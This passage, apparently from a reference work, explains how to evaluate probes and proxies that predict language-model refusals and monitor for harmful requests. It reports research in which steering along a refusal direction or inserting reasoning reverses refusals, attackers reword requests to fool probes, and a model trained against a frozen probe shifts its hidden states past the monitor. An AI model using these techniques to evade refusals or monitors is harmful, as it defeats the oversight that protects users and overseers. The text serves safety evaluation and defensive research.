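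$$\text{follow rate} = \Pr\left[T(h') = P(h') \mid P(h') \neq P(h),\ T(h) = P(h)\right]$$

The baseline is a change of the same size in a random direction, since any large disturbance can alter a response. In the example above, changing the weapon number always flips the probe's output but never the model's decision, so the follow rate is zero, whereas a probe that read intent would score 100%.

A follow rate well above the baseline means the later layers respond to what the probe reads. A low rate usually means they don't, but the model may also store the same information somewhere the change didn't reach.

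*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes the best-known intervention on refusal. For each of several chat models, the researchers found a direction by subtracting average hidden states, as Noël later did. Removing this direction from the hidden states largely stopped the models from refusing 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The paper concludes that a single direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. If so, a refusal proxy should read that direction.

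However, a direction can pass a test like this, where pushing the model's state along it changes the decision, without being the one the model uses. The cosine of two directions measures their overlap, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. If a probe's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the model's real refusal direction, moving the state 10 units along the probe's direction also moves it 5 units along the real one, so a big enough push will change the decision. The test is more convincing when the push is no larger than the differences in state between real prompts.

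### Exchanging states between prompts

An exchange test takes the new value from a real prompt, so the researcher doesn't have to choose the size of the change. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt $s$ and records $q_s$, the quantity that the probe reads. They then run the model on a base prompt $b$, replace the same quantity with $q_s$ and let the model finish. The probe's prediction for the altered state is now the same as for the source prompt. If the model's decision depends on this quantity, the decision should change to match that prediction.

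The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines it as the share of exchanges that have the same effect in a network and in a simpler model of it. For a linear probe, this becomes

$$\text{IIA} = \Pr_{b,s}\left[T(h_b \text{ with } q_s) = P(s)\right]$$

Most random pairs of prompts provide little information. If a model refuses 10% of prompts and the probe always matches it, both prompts in a random pair get the same decision 82% of the time, so a model that ignored every exchange would still score 82%. Researchers can avoid this by using only pairs in which the probe predicts different decisions for the two prompts, where such a model would score zero.

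An example in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) shows that perfect fidelity doesn't guarantee a perfect exchange score. A small network and a simple logical program gave the same answers on all four possible inputs. Each of the program's two intermediate variables could be exchanged between 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which made 32 exchanges. The network and the program disagreed after six of them, so the score was 81.25%.

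Researchers can also train a proxy to predict how changes to the input affect the model's output. Wu and colleagues trained proxies to match a model that rates restaurant reviews, using both the original reviews and versions that people had edited to change one thing, such as the opinion of the food. In one design, they trained the proxy so that swapping part of its hidden state would reproduce the edit's effect on the model's output. A safety proxy could be trained the same way on pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's intent.

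In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used exchange tests to study refusal directly. The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and 42 pairs of matched requests. In an illustrative pair, one user wants to embezzle money from an employer and the other wants to manage the employer's money honestly. The score was the effect of exchanging only the hidden-state directions related to moral content, divided by the effect of exchanging the entire hidden state.

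| Directions exchanged | Share of effect on moral judgment | Share of effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Adding more directions kept increasing the effect on moral judgment, but the effect on refusal leveled off. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on a narrow signal of harm rather than on its wider moral knowledge. About three quarters of what moved refusal lay outside the 16 directions.

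This evidence is only suggestive. The 95% interval for the 0.24 figure for refusal ran from 0.13 to 0.41, and a direct comparison found no statistically significant difference between refusal and judgment. The experiment also measured shifts in the model's internal refusal signal, not actual refusals, and OLMo refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a separate test. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, exchanging the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment. A probe design that passes an exchange test on one model therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on another model.

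### Whether there is one decision to extract

All these tests assume that the model has an internal safety decision for a probe to read. Several studies suggest that the model has more than one relevant signal.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. The informative cases were harmful requests the model answered and harmless ones it refused. Their hidden states resembled those of other equally harmful or harmless prompts at the end of the instruction, but those of prompts that got the same decision at the end of the whole prompt. A probe trained on refusals may therefore read mainly harmfulness at the first token and mainly refusal a few tokens later.

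As mentioned earlier, pushing along the refusal direction usually leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged. The researchers tested this with a fixed question, asking a model whether a request could cause harm and telling it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Pushing its hidden state along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction left it at "No". In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

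A reader of the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong pointed out that "No" is an answer in this test, not a refusal. The researchers replied that their refusal direction may simply make the model produce words associated with refusing. If so, the answer about the cake might have stayed at "No" whether or not the model judged the request harmful. This fits their example of a request about a bomb, where pushing along the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

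Attempts to replicate the harmfulness result have had mixed success. Reblitz-Richardson found that pushing along a harm direction reversed 33% of replies from Qwen2.5-14B. The same method reversed 23% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B, but none in a later run with tighter controls. The evidence that models store harm and refusal separately is therefore stronger than the evidence that the two have separate effects. The separation may also depend on training, since *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method designed to link the two directions.

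Refusal itself may involve several directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included refusals of harmful requests, of questions with missing information and of tasks the model can't do. For each category, they calculated a direction from 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6.

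Pushing along any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals they produced. For example, one made the model stress that it wasn't human, and another made it say that it didn't understand. Joad and colleagues also broke the hidden states down into simpler features and found that many kinds of refusal share a core of features, while other features are specific to certain topics or styles.

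Removing a direction had less consistent effects. The table shows the share of refusals of harmful prompts that disappeared.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one category (range over 11) | 1–74% | 14–39% | 0–14% |
| From a mix of all categories | 87% | 70% | 81% |

A defender of the single-direction view could explain much of this by treating the 11 directions as rough estimates of one refusal direction, each distorted by the topics and wording of its prompts. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.4 to 0.6 is a large overlap. Noël found that even directions for the same concept, awareness of being tested, had an average cosine of only 0.37 when the prompts were worded differently.

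The effects of pushing and removing also fit this explanation. Pushing along a direction with a cosine of 0.5 to the real one works if the push is strong enough, but removing that direction takes away only $0.5^2$, or a quarter, of a signal that lies entirely along the real one. A mix of categories would average out the distortions and give a better estimate of the real direction, so removing that estimate would have a larger effect.

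The differences in style are harder to explain with a single direction. Joad and colleagues also report that removing a safety direction suppressed safety refusals but left 30% to 50% of some other kinds of refusal in place. That result is hard to reconcile with their pooled test, in which removing the same direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals. Still, a safety proxy doesn't need to predict whether a model will decline an incomplete question. The directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for other refusals, so one linear probe may be enough to predict safety refusals.

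A reasoning model's decision can also depend on the reasoning it writes. Yang and colleagues tested how much it does, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They pushed the model's hidden states away from refusal and varied what happened to the written reasoning.

| Hidden states | Written reasoning | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Original text | 39–43% |
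| Changed | None | 70% |
| Changed | New text written during the change | 94% |
| Unchanged | Text from the changed run | 48% |

The original reasoning helped keep the refusals in place, and the new reasoning reversed about half of them without any change to the hidden states. The reasoning text therefore has effects on the decision that a probe at the end of the prompt can't measure directly. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a similar effect in GPT-OSS-20B, which refused all seven harmless requests after Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning for treating them as harmful.

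The single-direction view could still be right, because a push along one direction reversed 94% of refusals once the model could rewrite its reasoning. The direction may start the process and the reasoning text may carry it forward. An intervention test of a proxy on a reasoning model therefore has to specify whether the reasoning stayed fixed. Yang and colleagues tested only one model, and their percentages for changed hidden states are the best results from any layer. With 100 requests, each percentage has a margin of error of up to ten points.

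### Limits of intervention tests

Interventions can create hidden states that no real prompt produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a circle. Suppose all real states lie within 1 unit of the center. Combining the first coordinate of the state (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 units from the center. So even swapping values between the states of two real prompts can produce a state that no real prompt would. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. But it could also activate a part of the network that real prompts never use, and the decision would then follow the probe for the wrong reason.

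Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this danger by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so they didn't change the models' normal answers. Liu and Chen then searched automatically for directions whose exchange would change a model's choice between "he" and "she". With the more visible kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of successful exchanges got most of their effect from the planted pathways. Measuring how far the altered state was from real ones did not reliably reveal this.

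A better check was to keep the later units within their normal ranges and see whether the effect survived. This worked well when the pathway pushed individual units outside those ranges, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful exchanges relied on units outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% in one setup that barred the search from using the most obvious directions. These results, none of which come from tasks involving refusals, suggest that the problem is rare in ordinary tests but more likely when a researcher searches hard for a direction that works.

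Several proxies can also pass the same exchange test. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, they reached a 100% exchange score on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

Requiring a linear mapping rules out this trick. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the restriction by noting that nobody has found a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. That could change, since researchers have found nonlinear examples in small networks. Different linear probes can also pass the same test if their directions overlap, so a high score is more informative if a control proxy fails it.

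Some uses of a proxy require only prediction. A company can use the weapon probe to estimate how many of next week's requests its model will refuse, if those requests resemble the test set. Reuter and Schulze's proxy for ChatGPT used only the text of the questions, so these tests of hidden states don't apply to it, but it could still forecast refusals. The weapon probe would, however, be a bad way to explain a refusal or predict the effect of rewording a request. It would attribute the refusal of the first prompt to the word "shoot" and wrongly predict that the model would help if the user asked about poisoning the neighbor instead.

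## Criteria for judging a proxy used in safety work

A proxy that is good enough for one kind of safety work can be useless for another. A company that wants to know why its model refuses medical questions can accept a proxy that attackers could easily fool, but a team measuring how well the model resists attacks can't accept one. The nine criteria below are this reference's synthesis, not an established standard.

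1. Name the use and the evaluation distribution, because the same proxy scores differently on different prompts.
2. Report the noise ceiling, because no proxy can predict decisions that the target model makes inconsistently.
3. Publish all four counts of agreement and disagreement, with confidence intervals, because a single percentage hides whether the proxy misses refusals or raises false alarms.
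4. Show the gain over a proxy that always gives the more common answer and over a control proxy, because either may agree with the target almost as often.
5. Report the share of the target's errors that the proxy reproduces, because a good harm detector also matches the target's correct decisions.
6. Test pairs of similar prompts that call for opposite decisions, because ordinary test sets contain few of them.
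7. Search for prompts that fool the proxy and, separately, for prompts that fool the target, because each search misses failures that the other would find.
8. If the claim concerns the model's internals, change what the proxy reads and see whether the decision follows, because a proxy can predict a decision from something that doesn't cause it.
9. Repeat the tests after every model update, because the model's decisions and its hidden states may both have changed.

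Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, shows why the counts and the paired prompts matter. He trained probes for harmful requests on five models and set each threshold to catch about 95% of ordinary harmful requests. He then tested the probes on 70 pairs of requests about the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. Their AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the ordinary requests to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs. The harmful request still scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of the pairs, but at the chosen thresholds the probes also blocked between 69% and 99% of the legitimate requests, including 69 of the 70 on a version of Llama.

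### Matching the criteria to the use

| Use | What the proxy has to match | Most important evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining refusals | The target's decisions on the prompts in question, and their causes | Paired prompts and interventions |
| Estimating robustness | The target's failures on chosen inputs | Searches against both the proxy and the target |
| Monitoring for harm | Outside labels of which requests are harmful | Harm caught and false alarms at the chosen threshold, including under attack |

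An explanation of a refusal implies that some change to the prompt would have changed the decision. A proxy used to explain refusals therefore needs local fidelity, and it must also pass an intervention test if the explanation refers to the model's hidden states.

A proxy can be used to estimate the target's robustness only if both fail on the same chosen inputs, because a proxy that is harder to fool would make the target look safer than it is.

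A monitor for harmful requests needs task accuracy, because a faithful copy of the target has the target's blind spots. Let $m_T$ be the share of harmful requests that the target answers, and $m_{both}$ the share that the target answers and the monitor also misses. The monitor then catches this share of the target's failures:

$$1 - \frac{m_{both}}{m_T}$$

If the target answers 5% of harmful requests and a monitor with independent errors misses 10%, both fail on 0.5%, so the monitor catches 90% of the target's failures. A monitor that copied the target's decisions perfectly would catch none, because it would make the same errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies essentially the same formula to two models that check the same factual claims. Pairs of probes, which read the models' hidden states, jointly accepted 9.1% of the false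 claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of written answers. The improvement came entirely from the probes' higher accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers. Reading hidden states therefore doesn't by itself make a monitor's errors independent.

A monitor can use the target model's hidden states without copying its refusals. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the model's recognition of harm intact. A detector based on this recognition performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a dedicated safety classifier, across several jailbreak methods.

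Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built monitors that use little compute to detect requests about biological weapons (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Anthropic, 2025). They trained the monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, labeled according to written rules about permitted content rather than the model's refusals. The test set included about 2,500 prompts from human attackers that had already drawn a harmful response from a Claude model, so a monitor that perfectly copied that model's decisions would have missed all of them.

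The better linear probes added almost no computation and performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model. Retraining only the model's last layer did slightly better than a classifier that would have increased computation by about 25%. The researchers scored the monitors only at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, since a monitor with a higher rate is impractical.

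The researchers acknowledge that nobody had attacked these monitors directly. The human attackers had targeted other Claude models and had no access to the probes. An attacker who knew about a probe might find it easier to fool than a separate classifier, partly because the probe depends on the hidden states of the model under attack. In a two-stage system, an attacker who fools the first stage, which uses less compute, also avoids the second.

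*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later tested a system against direct attack. In this system, a linear probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious vulnerability. None found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. This is strong evidence for the combined system, but it doesn't show how well the probe would work alone.

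A monitor's rank among its competitors can depend on the test. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* tests its probe separately on isolated harmful requests, benign coding work, and successful attacks found by an outside team. The probe defended well against the attacks, but language-model classifiers did better on isolated requests at low false-alarm rates.

### How many prompts an audit needs

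Suppose a proxy disagrees with its target on a share $\delta$ of prompts. The chance of seeing no disagreement in $n$ independent random prompts is $(1-\delta)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-\delta)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 prompts produce no disagreement, they support a claim that the disagreement rate is at most 1%, and 3,000 support a claim of at most 0.1%. Eypasch, Lefering et al. (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting complication rates of zero. The rule works well for samples of more than 30. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same calculation to safety tests of language models and gives the exact sample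 sizes as 299 and 2,995.

The target's randomness makes some disagreements likely, so the table shows how many prompts an audit needs to support the same claims when it finds a few.

| Disagreements found | At most 5% | At most 1% | At most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,290 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | about 10,500 |

Researchers have to choose the sample size in advance, because the bound no longer holds if they keep adding prompts until the result looks good. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) makes this point about a similar audit.

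The prompts also have to be independent. Suppose 3,000 prompts consist of 300 requests with ten rewordings each. If results within each group have a correlation $\rho$, a standard approximation is to divide the sample size by $1+(10-1)\rho$. A correlation of 0.1 reduces the 3,000 prompts to the equivalent of about 1,580, and they are equivalent to only 300 if all ten rewordings always give the same result.

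Auditors should also state what they counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model. The model answered each of 328 prompts five times, and on 4 of the prompts it gave a response judged more harmful than a reference refusal. The report omits how many of the 1,640 responses were judged this way, so readers can't calculate the risk from a single response, which is what a user receives.

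Small groups of prompts need their own samples, as borderline prompts do. If 1% of prompts are in Hindi, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about 30 of them, and even perfect agreement on those 30 is consistent with a disagreement rate of almost 10% in Hindi. Researchers can instead divide the distribution into strata, such as languages or topics, and sample each one separately. Supporting a claim that the disagreement rate is below 1% in each of five strata takes about 300 prompts per stratum, or 1,500 in total, with no disagreements among them. To have 95% confidence that all five claims are true, researchers need 99% confidence in each, which raises the total to 2,295.

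None of these bounds applies to inputs that an attacker chooses. If the proxy and the target disagree on one prompt in 2,000, a random sample of 3,000 prompts has a 22% chance of containing no disagreement. Such a sample also gives no information about how hard it is for an attacker to find a disagreement.

When testing attacks, each whole search counts as one trial. Kaur notes that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last response, has run only one trial. If 59 independent searches of the same kind all failed, we could be 95% confident that this kind of search succeeds at most 5% of the time, but a different kind might still succeed easily.

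A failed search for disagreements is informative only if the same method would have succeeded against a bad proxy. Researchers can check this by running the method on a proxy with a known disagreement. Suppose the search succeeds 90% of the time against bad proxies and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. A failure is then nine times as likely with an acceptable proxy as with a bad one, so it is good evidence that the proxy is acceptable. If the search succeeds 90% of the time against both, a failure is not evidence either way.

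### Repeating the tests after an update

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models and retested them unchanged after the models were updated in various ways. Fine-tuning (further training) lowered a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did so in at most about 3% of cases. Duan concludes that probes should be retested by default after fine-tuning.

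Probes labeled "refusal-compliance" were the most stable in Duan's study, with large drops in only 7.9% of cases. But their labels came from the safe and unsafe categories of the XSTest prompts, not from the models' responses, so the result doesn't show that a refusal proxy would keep its fidelity. The stability also may not hold for other models, since *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on a smaller Qwen model lost 8 to 10 AUROC points after fine-tuning on refusals.

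Checking AUROC alone can miss a large change in a proxy's false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that harm probes flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the models. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18, because an update can shift all the scores past a threshold without changing their order.

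Running stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a new threshold brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons in the study's first phase. This repair needs no new labels, but the stored prompts must be trustworthy. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with carefully chosen harmful prompts, the probes with reset thresholds flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

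An updated model may refuse different prompts, so researchers using a refusal proxy have to collect new responses and compare the proxy with them, as well as reset the threshold.

### An invented audit

The company, the models and all the numbers in this example are invented. A company runs a chat model and has trained a linear probe to predict its refusals. It wants to use the probe to explain refusals, to estimate how well the model resists attacks and to monitor for harmful requests. Before the audit, it sets a requirement for each use:

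- To explain refusals, the proxy has to reproduce at least 70% of the decisions that change when a user rewords a request. The target's decision also has to follow the proxy's in most interventions.
- To estimate robustness, the proxy's estimate of how often attacks succeed has to be within five percentage points of the target's real rate.
- To monitor for harm, the proxy has to catch at least half of the harmful requests that the target answers.

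The auditors draw 5,000 requests at random from those that a keyword filter marked as sensitive in the past month. None of these requests were in the proxy's training data. The auditors record the target's majority decision over five responses to each request, and people label 1,500 of the requests harmful.

| | Target refuses | Target complies |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy predicts refusal | 1,200 | 100 |
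| Proxy predicts compliance | 100 | 3,600 |

Raw agreement is 96%, with a 95% confidence interval from 95.4% to 96.5%. A proxy that always predicted compliance would score 74%.

To estimate the noise ceiling, the auditors collect five more responses per request and find that the majority decision is the same 98% of the time. If a model's repeated decisions match at a rate $s$, the ceiling lies between $s$ and $(1+s)/2$, here between 98% and 99%. So randomness in the target accounts for at most about half of the proxy's 4% disagreement.

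The auditors also train a control proxy of the same design on harm labels.

| | Extracted proxy | Control proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement with the target | 96.0% | 91.7% |
| Target's 400 errors reproduced | 80% | 30% |
| Target's 4,600 correct decisions matched | 97.4% | 97.1% |
| All 1,500 harmful requests caught | 78.7% | 90.0% |
| The 300 harmful requests that the target answered, caught | 20% | 70% |
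| The 3,500 harmless requests flagged | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The two proxies match the target's correct decisions almost equally well. The extracted proxy's advantage in raw agreement comes mostly from repeating the target's mistakes, which is good evidence that it has learned something specific to this model.

For the first use, explaining refusals, the auditors collect 300 pairs of paraphrases to which the target gives opposite decisions. The extracted proxy gets both decisions right in 234 pairs, or 78% (interval about 73% to 83%), while the control does so in 90. On another 300 pairs, where the target gives both prompts the same decision, the proxy wrongly predicts a change in 12. Next, the auditors alter the quantity that the probe reads, by no more than it varies between real prompts. The target's decision changes with the probe's in 164 of 200 cases, compared with 10 of 200 for random changes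 of the same size. The proxy meets the requirement for explaining refusals, although roughly one explanation in five may be wrong.

For the second use, attackers reword 1,000 requests that both the proxy and the target refuse, without using the proxy to guide them. People check that every reworded request is still harmful. The target answers 200 of them. The proxy predicts that the target will answer 60, and 50 of those predictions are correct. The attackers' success rate is therefore 20%, but the proxy's predictions give an estimate of 6% and identify only a quarter of the target's failures.

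A separate search against the proxy finds 300 rewordings that fool it, and 180 of these (60%) also work on the target. When the same search is run against the control, only 35% of the resulting rewordings work on the target. The proxy is therefore a good source of attacks to try on the target, although it fails as a measure of robustness.

The first set of 5,000 requests is enough to judge the proxy for the third use. The proxy catches 60 of the 300 harmful requests that the target answered, far fewer than half. The control catches 210 of them and raises slightly fewer false alarms.

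| Use | Deciding result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining refusals | Reproduces 78% of changed decisions, and the target usually follows interventions | Accept for sensitive requests like those tested |
| Estimating robustness | Estimates a 6% attack success rate instead of 20% | Reject as an estimate, but keep for finding attacks |
| Monitoring for harm | Catches 20% of the harmful requests the target answers | Reject in favor of the control, which still needs testing under direct attack |

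### Objections

The full hypothetical audit needs 50,000 responses for the first 5,000 requests alone, which is manageable, since Larsen collected even more for his study. Human time is the larger burden. Labeling 5,000 requests for harm at one minute each would take about 83 hours, and hiring skilled attackers would cost more.

Few proxies need every test. A team that only wants a monitor can skip the interventions and the comparison with the target's refusals. It can also start with the test that the proxy is most likely to fail. If the auditors had first checked 30 of the harmful requests that the target answered, and the proxy had caught six of them, the confidence interval for the share it catches would have run from about 8% to 39%, entirely below the required half.

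Another objection is that the criteria set no threshold for passing. Burger argues that no universal threshold exists, because the acceptable error depends on the application and the consequences of a mistake. A company can still derive a threshold from those consequences. Kaur's calculation assumes that approving an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe. The evidence then has to favor safety by 100 to 1. Distinguishing a harm rate of 0.5% from one of 1% to that standard requires 915 prompts without a failure, and distinguishing 0.05% from 0.1% requires 9,204. The same calculation works for rates of disagreement.

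Evaluators can choose between two proxies without setting a minimum acceptable score. The invented company could have preferred the control as a monitor without deciding how many missed requests it would tolerate.

Developers who know the tests can tune proxies to pass them. Suppose a developer tries 20 proxies that each disagree with the target on 1% of prompts, and tests each on its own random sample of 300. The chance that at least one shows no disagreements is about 63%, and the developer might then report only that one. Correcting for 20 attempts requires about 600 prompts per proxy instead of 300. It is safer to test the chosen proxy once more on prompts that played no part in the choice. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes such a design for classifiers that screen out attacks. The design uses one set of examples to generate candidates,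 a second to select and certify one, and a third only for the final evaluation.

Tuning can also produce a real improvement. Schwarz found that training on matched pairs restored the distinction between harmful and legitimate requests in all three models he tried it on. A proxy has improved if it passes on new pairs after such training, but if it passes only on pairs its developer has already seen, it may have memorized them.

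Developers can also train the target against the proxy, which is harder to detect from the proxy's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that when a model was trained against a frozen probe, its hidden states shifted across the probe's fixed boundary, so the probe missed the harmful signal. Probes refitted during training could still find it. A company that uses a proxy's score to train its model should therefore fit a new proxy afterwards and audit it on fresh responses.
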